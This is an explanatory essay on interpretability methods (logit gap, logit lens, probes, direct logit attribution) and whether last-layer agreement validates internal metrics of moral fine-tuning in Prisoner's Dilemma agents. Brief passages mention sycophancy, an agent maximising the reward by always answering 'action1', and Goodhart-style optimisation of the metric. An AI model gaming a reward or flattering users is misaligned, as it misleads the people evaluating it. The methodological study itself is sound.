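# Does final-layer agreement with behaviour validate internal metrics of moral fine-tuning?

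## How is a moral choice trained, tested and read from inside a model?

Moral fine-tuning trains a language model further, with rewards or examples, to make its choices follow a stated moral rule. Researchers usually measure the trained model's behaviour by running it, then recording and counting the actions or text it generates. The model also carries out many intermediate calculations before it generates anything, and researchers with access to its weights can record the resulting values, called activations. From these they can compute an internal metric, a number that they take to express the model's leaning towards one choice.

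Language models process text in a stack of layers, and an internal metric often has one value per layer. Final-layer agreement means that the value at the last layer favours the choice the model then makes. How much evidence this gives that the metric is valid depends on how the choice came about, how researchers calculate the metric, and what they mean by "valid".

### A moral rule inside a game

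Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) give a compact example of moral fine-tuning in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*. They trained a small language model to play the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. The first number in each cell below is the agent's score and the second is the opponent's.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
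|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The conference slides of Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) list two motives for defecting, greed and fear. Greed applies when the opponent cooperates, since defecting earns 4 points instead of 3. Fear applies when the opponent defects, since cooperating earns nothing and defecting earns 1 point. In a single round, defecting therefore earns more whatever the opponent does, but if both players defect, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 each they would get by both cooperating. When the game is repeated, players can reward or punish each other for earlier moves. Tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy, is to cooperate first and then copy the other player's last move.

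The game suits research on moral training because a moral rule has an exact meaning in it. For example, "Do not defect against someone who has just cooperated" forbids specific moves, so anyone can count the violations.

Tennant and colleagues used Gemma2-2b-it, an open Google DeepMind model with roughly 2.6 billion parameters, already trained to follow instructions. They chose a small model because, they argue, many deployed agents will have to run on cheap hardware. Their prompt contains the payoff table, each player's action in the previous round, and a question about which action the model would take "in order to achieve the highest possible score in points". It does not mention the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation or defection. They labelled the two actions "action1" and "action2" so that the model could not simply recall a famous game from its earlier training data.

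*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) later supported that caution. Four instruction-tuned models with no moral fine-tuning played a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs. The three larger models cooperated in every round when the prompt named the actions Cooperate and Defect. Much of this apparent cooperative policy depended on these labels, since the three models' cooperation fell to between 36 and 52 per cent in a disguised version of the game that named the actions Circle and Square.

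### Three rewards

Tennant and colleagues trained the model for 1,000 episodes in their core experiments. Each episode began with a randomly chosen pair of previous moves, which was included in the prompt. The model then played a batch of rounds against an opponent and received a reward for each answer, after which its weights were updated once. The updates used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. PPO makes answers more probable if they received more reward than expected and less probable if they received less, while limiting how far each update can shift the model. The opponent was either a fixed tit-for-tat player or a second language model that was learning at the same time. Additional runs used opponents that played at random, always defected or always cooperated.

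What makes the training moral, or fails to, is the reward. Write $M$ for the model, $O$ for its opponent, $a^t$ for an action in round $t$, and $R_{\text{game}}$ for points from the payoff table. The selfish baseline, which the paper calls the game reward, is just the model's own points:

$$R^t_M = R^t_{M,\text{game}}$$

The deontological reward takes its name from the school of ethics that judges an act by its conformity to a norm. It ignores points altogether and subtracts a fixed penalty $\xi$ when the model breaks the norm against betraying a cooperator:

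$$R^t_M = \begin{cases} -\xi & \text{if } a^t_M = D \text{ and } a^{t-1}_O = C \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The utilitarian reward follows the view that an act is right if it maximises the welfare of everyone affected, so it adds up both players' points:

$$R^t_M = R^t_{M,\text{game}} + R^t_{O,\text{game}}$$

A fourth reward combines the game points with the deontological penalty. All four include a separate penalty for any answer other than the two legal strings. Tennant and colleagues decided not to block illegal answers by forcing the model to choose between two tokens, partly because a model trained under such a restriction might hide undesirable behaviour that free generation would expose.

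Under the utilitarian reward, mutual cooperation is worth 6, a mixed outcome 4 and mutual defection 2. Cooperating therefore adds 2 to the total whatever the opponent does, so the best policy is to always cooperate. The deontological reward is far less demanding. Its maximum is zero, which a player gets by never incurring the penalty. Always cooperating achieves this, and so does cooperating only after the opponent has cooperated.

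### What the training produced

Tennant and colleagues sorted the model's moves into four categories, based on whether the model cooperated or defected and whether its opponent had just cooperated or defected. The model learned to defect when it was trained with the game reward against a tit-for-tat opponent. This was short-sighted, because steady defection against tit-for-tat earns 4 points once and then 1 point a round, while steady cooperation earns 3 points a round.

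With the deontological reward, the model soon stopped defecting against cooperators almost entirely. It also came to prefer cooperation in general, which Tennant and colleagues point out the reward did not directly encourage, since defecting against a defector carried no penalty. With the utilitarian reward, the model reached mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat. With the combined reward, it followed the rule more literally, cooperating in about half of all moves and defecting only against opponents who had not just cooperated. When two language models trained against each other, the results for the game and deontological rewards were much the same, while the utilitarian and combined agents defected slightly more.

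The researchers also asked whether moral training could undo a selfish habit. They trained models on the game reward for the first 500 episodes, then on a deontological or utilitarian reward for the last 500. Cooperation rose after the switch but ended training below the level of models given a moral reward throughout. In later tests, though, the retrained models played much like those models. Only the switch from game to utilitarian reward was unstable, with moral reward varying widely during training.

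To check whether the labels affected the results, Tennant and colleagues repeated the selfish baseline with the two labels' meanings swapped, so that action2 meant cooperation. The model cooperated slightly more at the start, but the overall course of learning stayed the same. They also shuffled the order of the two labels in all prompts.

To test transfer, Tennant and colleagues gave the trained models four other matrix games, in the same format as the training prompt but with different payoffs. They conclude that "certain moral strategies" carried over to several of these games. This is evidence that the training did more than teach the models a fixed response to one payoff table, but the test of transfer is narrow because the wording of the prompt stayed the same. They also tried looser wordings of the original game and three unrelated prompts that call for an action. A later study, *Pedagogical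 Games*, looks for transfer to environments that do not resemble the training games.

Moral choices can also be trained without rewards, by supervised fine-tuning on worked examples. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) does this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, using examples from a sequential version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The answers to imitate are the best moves calculated from two utility functions, one for a purely self-interested player and one for a morally motivated player. The training used OpenAI's commercial interface, which does not expose activations, so outsiders can test such a model only by its outputs. Gemma 2 has open weights, so outsiders can also test its activations.

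### From a prompt to an action

A prompt might describe a last round in which the agent defected and the opponent cooperated. The model first splits this text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024) describes a vocabulary of about 256,000 entries and a tokenizer that splits numbers into separate digits, so "action1" and "action2" cannot be single tokens. These labels for cooperating and defecting differ only in the final digit, which the model produces after it has written "action". A reading taken at the start of the answer would come too early to separate the two choices.

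Each token selects a vector from a table, and in the smallest Gemma 2 model this vector has 2,304 entries. It then passes through 26 layers. Every layer contains an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward step, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention is how the opponent's last move, stated in the middle of the prompt, can affect the answer at the end. Neither step replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that after layer $\ell$

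$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + u_\ell$$

where $u_\ell$ is the layer's total contribution. This running sum is the residual stream. By the last layer it holds the original token vector plus 26 contributions.

To turn the sum into a prediction, the model first normalises it. Gemma 2 uses a method called RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then scales each entry by a learned weight. The normalised vector next meets the output matrix, $W_U$, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the vector by a column gives that token's logit, its raw score as a candidate for the next token. A textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, puts this last stage in one line:

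$$p = \text{Softmax}(\text{LN}(h_L)\,W_U)$$

Here $L$ is the last layer and LN is the final normalisation. The softmax function converts the logits $z$ into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. *Gemma 2* first replaces each logit $z_i$ with $30\tanh(z_i/30)$, which keeps all logits between −30 and 30 without changing their order.

A decoding rule then picks the token. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest score. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after dividing all logits by a constant called the temperature. A temperature below 1 makes the most likely token even more likely. The model appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process for the next one. The researcher counts the finished string as the action.

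### The logit gap

The simplest internal metric for a two-way choice subtracts one logit from the other:

$$\Delta = z_C - z_D$$

In the running example, $z_C$ is the score of the digit 1 and $z_D$ is the score of the digit 2, both at the position after "action". A positive gap $\Delta = z_C - z_D$ means the model favours cooperation. If we ignore all other tokens, the probability of cooperating at temperature 1 is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$.

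Suppose the output matrix gives the digit 1 a score of 12 and the digit 2 a score of 10. The gap is 2 and the two-way probability of cooperation is 0.88. In Gemma 2, the cap then changes 12 to 11.40 and 10 to 9.65, so the gap that reaches the softmax is 1.75 and the probability is 0.85. A researcher who forgot the cap would get the right sign but overstate the gap. The gap also leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. A third token could outscore both digits, and the model would then produce an illegal answer even though the gap still favoured cooperation.

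### The logit lens

The formula for the output uses only the last state of the residual stream. But every earlier state is a vector of the same length, so nothing prevents a researcher from putting it through the same final steps:

$$z^{(\ell)} = \text{LN}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

This is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong. It gives the scores the model would have produced if it had stopped after layer $\ell$. The difference between two of those scores is the logit gap at that layer, and it can be computed for every layer.

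In a simplified example, the residual stream has only two entries, the column for Cooperate is (1, 0), the column for Defect is (0, 1), and the learned weights and the cap are left out. After some early layer, the stream is (1, 3). Its root mean square is $\sqrt{(1+9)/2} = 2.24$, so the normalised vector is (0.45, 1.34), the gap is −0.89 and the two-way probability of cooperation is 0.29. Later layers add (3, −1), which brings the stream to (4, 2). The normalised vector becomes (1.26, 0.63), the gap 0.63 and the probability 0.65. The lens therefore shows a lean towards defection after the early layer that has changed to a lean towards cooperation by the end.

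Real models show swings of this kind. In the 32-layer Llama-3-8B, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that the lens gave Defect the higher probability through layer 23. The probability of cooperation then rose to 0.952 at layer 30 and fell to 0.393 at the final layer. They state that the final-layer figure equals the model's output over the two actions "by construction", and their code confirmed this in every run. The layer-30 figure can't be checked in this way because the model never produces an output from that layer.

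### The probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recover some label from activations. The most common type is linear, and for a two-way label it takes the form

$$P(\text{label} = 1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Fitting the classifier to labelled examples sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Suppose it gives $w = (1, -0.5)$ and $b = -1$. For the late stream (4, 2), the sum is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. For the early stream (1, 3), the sum is 1 − 1.5 − 1 = −1.5, which gives a probability of 0.18.

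In this example the probe and the lens point towards the same choice. The lens uses the model's own output matrix and needs no training, whereas a probe learns its direction from a label the researcher supplies, which the model may not use at all. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos trained a probe to tell which of two game histories a prompt contained, and it scored 100 per cent at every layer. They attach little weight to this score because each history repeated one pattern throughout and the two sets were perfectly separable from the start.

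They also could not train a probe for the model's own choice, because a classifier needs examples of both classes and Llama-3-8B favoured Defect on all 100 of their prompts. Anyone studying successful moral fine-tuning should expect the same problem, because a deontologically trained agent that cooperates nearly all the time provides few examples of defection, and fewer still as training becomes more complete.

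One way round this is to train the probe under one condition and apply it, unchanged, under another. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) did this for a related task, sycophancy (a model's tendency to give way to the opinions of others). It trained a four-way probe at each layer on questions without social pressure, froze it, and then applied it to the same kind of question with pressure added. In the condition with the strongest effect, the final-layer probe was right 0.5 per cent of the time, and the model gave way in 99.75 per cent of cases. A probe that had merely lost the signal would have scored around 25 per cent, the rate expected from guessing, so the much lower score indicates that the activations had moved towards a different answer.

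Researchers have begun to use these tools on moral material. *Decoded but Unused* (2026) applies probes, the logit lens and activation patching to a hundred moral dilemmas. Activation patching means copying activations from one run into another to see whether the output changes. The paper's stated aim is to separate what a network represents from what reaches the output.

### What it means for a metric to be valid

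Suppose someone computes the logit gap for the deontological agent at every layer, finds that it favours cooperation at the final layer, and calls the metric valid. "Valid" could mean any of three things here.

Validating a metric could mean confirming that the researcher computed it correctly. The program must read the right token position, apply the right normalisation, include the cap and not confuse the two digits. Such mistakes are easy to make and hard to see, and comparing the metric with the model's output is a good way to catch them. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos use the equality at the last layer for this purpose.

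It could mean that the metric predicts behaviour. Values computed on one set of prompts would then have to predict what the model does in runs not used to compute them, such as other game histories, other payoff tables or answers written as free text. A metric can pass the first test and fail this one, because the gap at a single token in a single prompt may be perfectly accurate and still predict the rate of cooperation over a long match poorly.

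Validating a metric could also mean showing that it captures its construct, the property it is supposed to stand for, which here is a disposition to act on a moral rule. Tennant and colleagues hope that training on one game might teach a model "a more general principle", and they worry that the values models appear to acquire from human feedback could be mimicry of their users. Their results show why the construct is hard to pin down. The deontological norm concerns only the opponent's previous move, so an agent that acted on the norm alone would have a reason to cooperate after cooperation and no reason either way after defection. The trained agent cooperated in both situations. A gap that favours cooperation in both fits an agent that follows the norm and also prefers to cooperate. It fits equally well an agent that has learned to write "action1" whatever the prompt contains, and such an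 agent would earn the highest possible deontological reward in the core training set-up.

### The inference under test

With these distinctions in place, the reasoning from final-layer agreement to a validated metric runs as follows.

1. Moral fine-tuning has changed the model's measured behaviour, so that it now cooperates where it used to defect.
2. Researchers can compute an internal metric, the logit gap between Cooperate and Defect, at every layer of the model.
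3. At the last layer, the metric favours the action that the model takes.
4. An internal metric that agrees with measured behaviour at the last layer measures the leaning that produces the behaviour.
5. Therefore the metric is a valid measure of the model's moral leaning, and its values at earlier layers and its changes under fine-tuning show where and how far the model has acquired a moral disposition.

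Tennant and colleagues do not make this argument. They base their conclusions on counted actions, which support premise 1. Premise 2 is a matter of definition. Premise 3 is an observation, though the architecture largely guarantees it when the gap is computed with the model's own output matrix. The argument rests mainly on premise 4, which is an inference from agreement to a leaning. Agreement is good evidence of correct computation, but the leaning belongs to the construct, and there is no evidence for that step.

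A defender of premise 4 could answer that we come to trust every instrument this way, by checking it against a known value before using it to measure unknown ones. That describes calibration fairly, but calibration is persuasive because the instrument could have failed the check. If the new thermometer's display takes its signal from the old one, the two will agree at any temperature, and their agreement shows only that the wiring works.

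The question matters in practice because a metric that people believe is validated is convenient to optimise. Reading a logit gap takes far less computation than running thousands of games, so a laboratory might reasonably choose between trained models by the size of the gap, or add the gap to the reward. A measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target (Goodhart's law). Optimisation or selection favours anything that raises the measure, including changes that leave the underlying property as it was, so the link between the measure and the property weakens.

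## Why does the last layer agree with what the model does?

The logit gap at the last layer agrees with a model's choice between two tokens because the decoding rule uses that gap to make the choice. This follows from simple algebra if each action is a single token and the gap and the behaviour come from the same model, prompt and settings. Real experiments do not always meet these conditions.

### From the last layer to an action

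A model's output can be written in terms of the state it has reached after any layer $\ell$, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) do in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. If $u_k$ is what layer $k$ adds to the residual stream, the logits are

$$z = \text{LN}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} u_k\Big)W_U$$

The logit lens replaces the sum of the later layers' contributions with zero. After layer 10 of a 26-layer model, this leaves out 16 contributions, so the reading may be far from the eventual output. After layer 26, no contributions remain, so the lens performs the model's own output calculation.

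The next step is from logits to probabilities. With temperature $T$, the log-probability of token $i$ is, in the form that *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives,

$$\log p_i = \frac{z_i}{T} - \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T}$$

The second term is the same for every token, so it disappears when we subtract one log-probability from another:

$$\log p_C - \log p_D = \frac{z_C - z_D}{T} = \frac{\Delta}{T}$$

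If cooperating and defecting are the only possible actions, then $p_D = 1 - p_C$, and solving for $p_C$ gives the sigmoid function of the gap divided by the temperature:

$$p_C = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

Suppose the last-layer gap is 2.2 and the temperature is 1. The probability of cooperating is then 0.90, so a researcher who samples 200 answers to the same prompt should count about 180 cooperations. The standard error of the observed frequency is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/200}$, or about 0.02, so the frequency will lie between 0.86 and 0.94 in roughly 95 per cent of such experiments. With 20,000 samples, the standard error falls to 0.002. The frequency approaches 0.90 as the sample grows, whatever the model has or hasn't learned about cooperation, because sampling only estimates a probability that the gap already determines.

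Temperature changes the behaviour and the prediction together. The same gap gives a cooperation rate of 0.99 at temperature 0.5 and 0.75 at temperature 2. Under greedy decoding, the model cooperates every time, provided no third token scores higher. If sampling allows other tokens and they take 5 per cent of the probability, the model cooperates in 85.5 per cent of samples and defects in 9.5 per cent. The ratio is still about 9 to 1, which is $e^{2.2}$.

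An outside auditor can calculate a model's last-layer gap from its outputs alone, by subtracting one token's log-probability from another's. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, use the same subtraction to study GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose providers keep the weights private but let users see the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Comparing the final value of this "internal" metric with sampled actions therefore means comparing two measurements of the output. Some studies don't sample actions at all. In *Decoded but Unused*, for example, the behavioural score and the last-layer lens reading are the same quantity, which shifts by +0.04 between framings in the pretrained model.

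### Mistakes that the comparison exposes

An identity in the mathematics need not hold in the code. The researcher's program has to repeat the model's last steps on recorded activations, and if the result does not match the model's output, something is wrong with the program or the set-up. Several common mistakes would produce a mismatch:

- The program reads the wrong token. Vocabularies often have separate entries for a word with and without a space in front of it. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, describes a software library for reading activations that tracks both forms of each answer. A program that looks up only the form the model rarely writes will return a score with little bearing on the choice.
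- It reads the wrong position, such as the start of the answer when the choice comes after the word "action".
- It leaves out the chat template. The instruction-tuned versions of *Gemma 2* learned from conversations with special tokens that mark where each turn starts and ends and whose turn it is. If the behavioural test includes these markers and the metric's run does not, the model is processing two different inputs.
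- It does not load the adapter. Many fine-tuning methods leave the original weights alone and save the changes as an adapter, a small separate set of weights. A program that loads only the original model will measure the activations of a model with no moral fine-tuning.
- It omits the final normalisation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) and *LLM Microscope* (2025) both give the logit lens as the hidden state multiplied by the output matrix, with no normalisation step. Anyone who coded that formula literally for a model that normalises first would get the wrong values.
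- It omits Gemma 2's cap on the final logits. The model also caps scores at 50 inside its attention layers, but the recorded activations already include the effect of that cap.

Software updates can also introduce errors. From version 4.54 of the widely used Transformers library, the layers of Qwen and Llama models returned their activations in a different format, which Dumas reports "caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments". Before the change, the first element of a layer's output contained the activations for all prompts in a batch. Afterwards, the same code would return the activations for the first prompt only. The nnterp library runs automatic tests whenever it loads a model, and these found the problem on the first day. Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks that do not guarantee correctness, and the same is true of last-layer agreement.

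A stricter comparison exposes more errors. In the loosest version, a researcher checks only whether the gap favours the action the model takes. This will usually miss an omitted normalisation, because dividing both logits by the same positive number cannot change which is larger. The learned weights can change the order, but they don't have to. The check will always miss an omitted cap, because capping preserves the order of the logits. In the earlier two-entry example, the final stream was (4, 2). Without normalisation, its gap is 2 instead of 0.63 and the probability of cooperation is 0.88 instead of 0.65, but both versions favour cooperation.

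Comparing the predicted probability with a sampled frequency is a stricter test, but it can't reliably detect small mistakes with few samples. In the earlier Gemma 2 example, omitting the cap raised the predicted probability from 0.85 to 0.88. That difference is only slightly larger than one standard error with 200 samples, and it would take about 1,400 samples to make it three. A missing adapter is easier to detect. If the original model has a gap of 0.1, the program will predict a cooperation rate of 0.52. A fine-tuned model that cooperates 90 per cent of the time over 200 samples will be about 18 standard errors away from that prediction.

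A better check is to compare the program's logits directly with the model's logits on the same prompt. These should be equal apart from rounding, with no sampling noise, so a handful of prompts is enough.

An exact match between the behavioural test and the metric cannot reveal a mistake they share. If both omit the chat template, their results will still match, even though nobody intends to use the model without it. They will also match if both swap the meanings of action1 and action2.

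### Many readouts share the same last layer

Passing the comparison leaves the readings at earlier layers almost entirely open. To see why, insert a linear map $A_\ell$, a matrix that turns one vector into another, before the normalisation at each layer:

$$z^{(\ell)} = \text{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell)W_U, \qquad A_L = I$$

Here $I$ is the identity map, which leaves every vector unchanged. The logit lens is the case where every map is the identity. But any other choice of maps at the earlier layers gives a readout that matches the output just as well at the last layer, because the readout there depends only on the last layer's map, which we have fixed.

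In the two-entry example, the stream was (1, 3) after an early layer and (4, 2) at the end. Here is what three different maps at the early layer produce:

| Map at the early layer | Vector after the map | Early gap | Early probability of cooperation | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both entries alone | (1, 3) | −0.89 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Divide the second entry by 3 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
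| Swap the two entries | (3, 1) | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

At the early layer, one readout shows the model leaning towards defection, one towards cooperation and one towards neither. All three give the same final gap, so comparing them with behaviour at the last layer gives no reason to prefer one over the others.

The ambiguity does not go away with more prompts. Let $w$ be the difference between the Cooperate and Defect columns of the output matrix, multiplied entry by entry by the learned normalisation weights. The map

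$$A = I - \frac{2ww^\top}{w^\top w}$$

reflects every vector across the plane perpendicular to $w$. A reflection keeps a vector's length, so RMSNorm divides by the same number as before, but it reverses the sign of the gap. If we use this map at layers 1 to 25 of Gemma 2 and the identity at layer 26, the new readout favours defection at every earlier layer where the logit lens favours cooperation, and the reverse, on every possible prompt. Both readouts still equal the model's output at the end. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, a full map at one layer has about 5.3 million entries. Across 25 layers, that is about 133 million numbers that last-layer agreement does nothing to constrain.

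Nobody would propose using the reflected readout, but researchers do use rival readouts of the same general form. Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens applies a learned linear map and an added constant at each layer, trained to match the model's final output as closely as possible. At the end of the last layer, the identity map already matches that output exactly.

The Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a matrix that describes how a small change in one layer's state would change the last layer's state at the same position and later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. At the last layer, a change affects only its own position, one for one, so the matrix is a multiple of the identity, and the normalisation removes the multiple.

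These methods must agree at the last layer, but they are designed to show different things at earlier layers. The tuned lens is designed to show the model's next token, and the Jacobian lens to show words the model is disposed to produce now or later. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five and "introspect deeply", words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" ranked near the top of the Jacobian lens until the final few layers, where the readout switched to the next token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that the tuned lens may obscure intermediate steps, because its learned maps can produce predictions that resemble the final output. Even when a tuned lens agrees with the output some way before the last layer, that agreement is therefore partly a product of how the lens was trained.

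One argument for the ordinary logit lens is that the identity is the natural map to choose. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream may keep roughly the same coordinates throughout. This is a reason to prefer the logit lens to its reflection, but it is a claim about the model's earlier layers and needs evidence from them. Belrose and colleagues found mixed evidence. The logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in their example, and at most layers it favoured some tokens over others by about 4 to 5 bits relative to the final output. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times larger than the other, differed by 0.0068 bits. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. The logit lens matches the output at the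 last layer in all of these models.

A readout that is exact at the last layer may still be inaccurate just before it, depending on how much the last layer changes the activations. Belrose and colleagues observed that the statistical structure of the activations often shifts sharply at the last layer. The lens readings that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos took from Llama-3-8B swung from cooperation to defection between layer 30 and the end, although the final reading matched the output exactly.

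A probe, by contrast, has its own learned weights, so it can disagree with the model's output even at the last layer. Agreement there is therefore stronger evidence that the probe works. But researchers usually fit a new probe at each layer, and a good probe at layer 26 is no reason to trust the one at layer 12.

### The weight of the evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way of saying how much last-layer agreement should change anyone's mind. An observation supports one hypothesis over another to the extent that it is more probable under the first. The ratio of the two probabilities, the likelihood ratio, multiplies the odds we gave the hypothesis beforehand. Let $V$ be the hypothesis that the readings at earlier layers validly measure the model's leaning. If the code is correct, then

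$$\frac{P(\text{agreement} \mid V)}{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{not } V)} = \frac{1}{1} = 1$$

The odds stay where they were. Repeating the comparison on 10,000 prompts multiplies them by 1 each time.

In practice the likelihood ratio is slightly above 1, because agreement makes a coding error less likely, and a coding error would also spoil the earlier readings. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the code is correct and, independently, a 50 per cent chance that the method is valid at earlier layers. The earlier readings are trustworthy only if both are true, so our initial confidence in them is 40 per cent. Suppose also that faulty code would still pass the comparison one time in ten. A pass then raises our confidence in the code from 80 to about 98 per cent and our confidence in the earlier readings from 40 to about 49 per cent, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 for those readings.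 Further passes can't raise our confidence in them above 50 per cent, because the comparison doesn't test whether the method is valid at earlier layers.

Only an observation whose result depends on what happens at the earlier layers would change that 50 per cent. Chlenski and colleagues show how much more closely models can match in their outputs than in what produced those outputs, though they compare models, not layers, and their main task is answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, not moral choice. For each pair among eleven models, they measured how well one model's gaps between the two answers predicted the other's. They then removed sentences from the prompts one at a time and measured how well the changes in one model's gap predicted the changes in the other's. The median proportion of variation explained was 0.72 for the gaps and 0.45 for the changes.

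Much of the agreement about outputs between an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and GPT-4o came from both models getting the same questions right. The proportion for the gaps was 0.66 over all questions, but only 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups of questions that shared a correct answer.

### Contributions that always add up

Direct logit attribution has a built-in agreement of its own. Researchers use it to divide the final gap among the parts of the model that wrote to the residual stream. Because the stream is a sum, and multiplication distributes over addition, the gap is a sum too. For a model with RMSNorm and no logit cap, let $r$ be the root mean square of the final stream and let $w$ again be the weighted difference between the two tokens' columns. Then

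$$\Delta = \frac{h_0 \cdot w}{r} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{u_\ell \cdot w}{r}$$

where $h_0$ is the original token vector. Each term is the direct contribution of one part, and a researcher can split a layer's term further between its attention and feed-forward steps.

In the two-entry example, the early state (1, 3) and the later addition (3, −1) sum to the final stream (4, 2), whose root mean square is 3.16. The early part contributes (1 − 3)/3.16 = −0.63 and the later part contributes (3 + 1)/3.16 = 1.26. The total is 0.63, which is the final gap. The contributions would add up to the final gap for any model and any prompt. A report on moral fine-tuning might still mention that they account for all of the model's final preference when it says that the later layers overcame an early lean towards defection.

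Checking the total is useful in the same limited way as checking the last layer. For instance, the direct logit attribution formula in van Duijn and colleagues' textbook normalises each layer's contribution separately. In our example this gives −0.89 and 1.79, which add up to 0.89 instead of 0.63. A researcher who expected exact contributions would see from the total that they need to divide every part by the same number.

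A correct total doesn't show that a part with a large contribution is responsible for the choice. An early layer might record that the opponent has just cooperated, in a direction that affects neither digit's score, so its direct contribution would be zero. If a later layer used that record to raise the score for cooperation, the whole increase would count as the later layer's contribution, even though the model wouldn't cooperate if the early layer were removed.

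The normalisation can hide an effect in the same way. Adding (3, 3) to the final stream (4, 2) raises both scores equally, so its direct contribution to the gap is zero. But the stream becomes (7, 5), which has a root mean square of 6.08, so the gap falls from 0.63 to 0.33. Chlenski and colleagues derived this indirect effect for the general case and found it was small in their experiments.

In Gemma 2, the contributions add up to the gap between the raw logits, but the cap then changes that gap nonlinearly before it becomes a probability. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) examines how this affects interventions on activations. On tasks with two possible labels, predictions from a linear approximation of the largest effect were off by a median of 28 per cent in Gemma 2, compared with 2.1 to 5.6 per cent in models without a cap. Removing the cap while keeping the weights and hidden states the same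 eliminated most but not all of the difference. The contributions are therefore an imperfect guide to Gemma 2's behaviour, even though they add up exactly to the raw logit gap.

### When agreement is all a metric needs

Researchers should still compare the last layer with the output before they interpret any other layer. The comparison takes very little computation, and a mismatch casts doubt on every value the program has produced.

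The last-layer gap is sufficient for some purposes, such as finding how likely a model is to cooperate on a particular prompt. It gives this probability in a single run, whereas sampling would take about 3,600 answers to estimate a probability of 0.90 to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. The gap can also separate models that look identical when researchers count their actions. At temperature 1, a model with a gap of 5 defects about once in 150 samples and a model with a gap of 8 about once in 3,000, so both could easily cooperate in all of 200 trials. A laboratory comparing two stages of moral fine-tuning would have good reason to report the gaps as well as the counts, because the identity at the last layer is sufficient for describing the model's output.

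## When can the last layer and measured behaviour disagree?

Many experiments don't meet the conditions that make the last-layer gap match the model's choice. An action may take several tokens, the model may write other text before it, or the metric and the behavioural test may use different prompts or decoding settings. The gap is then only a prediction of behaviour, and it can be wrong even when the code is correct.

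### Actions of several tokens

For a prompt $x$ and an action made of the tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the probability is a product:

$$P(a \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} p(a_j \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})$$

A gap at the first position compares only the first tokens of the two answers. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Cooperate" into "Co" and "operate" but keeps "Defect" whole, and the model gives "Co" a probability of 0.6 and "Defect" 0.4. The gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, which favours cooperation. But if the model follows "Co" with "operate" only half the time, and otherwise writes words such as "Continue", it will cooperate in 30 per cent of samples, defect in 40 per cent and give an illegal answer in the rest. Under greedy decoding, the same model would always cooperate if "operate" were the most likely token after "Co".

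Summing the log-probabilities of each action's tokens restores the exact match between the last layer and behaviour, unless the researcher then adjusts for length. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of measuring a model's values, including one that scores each complete answer by its perplexity. Perplexity adjusts for length because its inverse is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.5 has an inverse perplexity of 0.5, while a four-token answer with a total probability of 0.2 has one of $0.2^{1/4}$, or about 0.67. The second answer therefore scores better, although the model would write it less than half as often as the first.

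### Free text

Models trained for conversation often begin with "Sure" or "I", or decline to answer. In those cases, a metric that compares only the letters A, B, C and D at the first position ranks tokens the model is not about to write. The last layer still gives the correct probabilities for the next token, but that token doesn't show which option the model chooses.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often a model's highest-scoring option at the first token differs from the option it chooses in a full written response. They gave six instruction-tuned models 414 survey questions about public issues, each with the options in ten different orders. The models wrote their responses with greedy decoding, and a classifier with 99 per cent accuracy on test data sorted the responses into the options. The two answers differed in up to 66.2 per cent of cases for the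 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, compared with 13.3 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter version.

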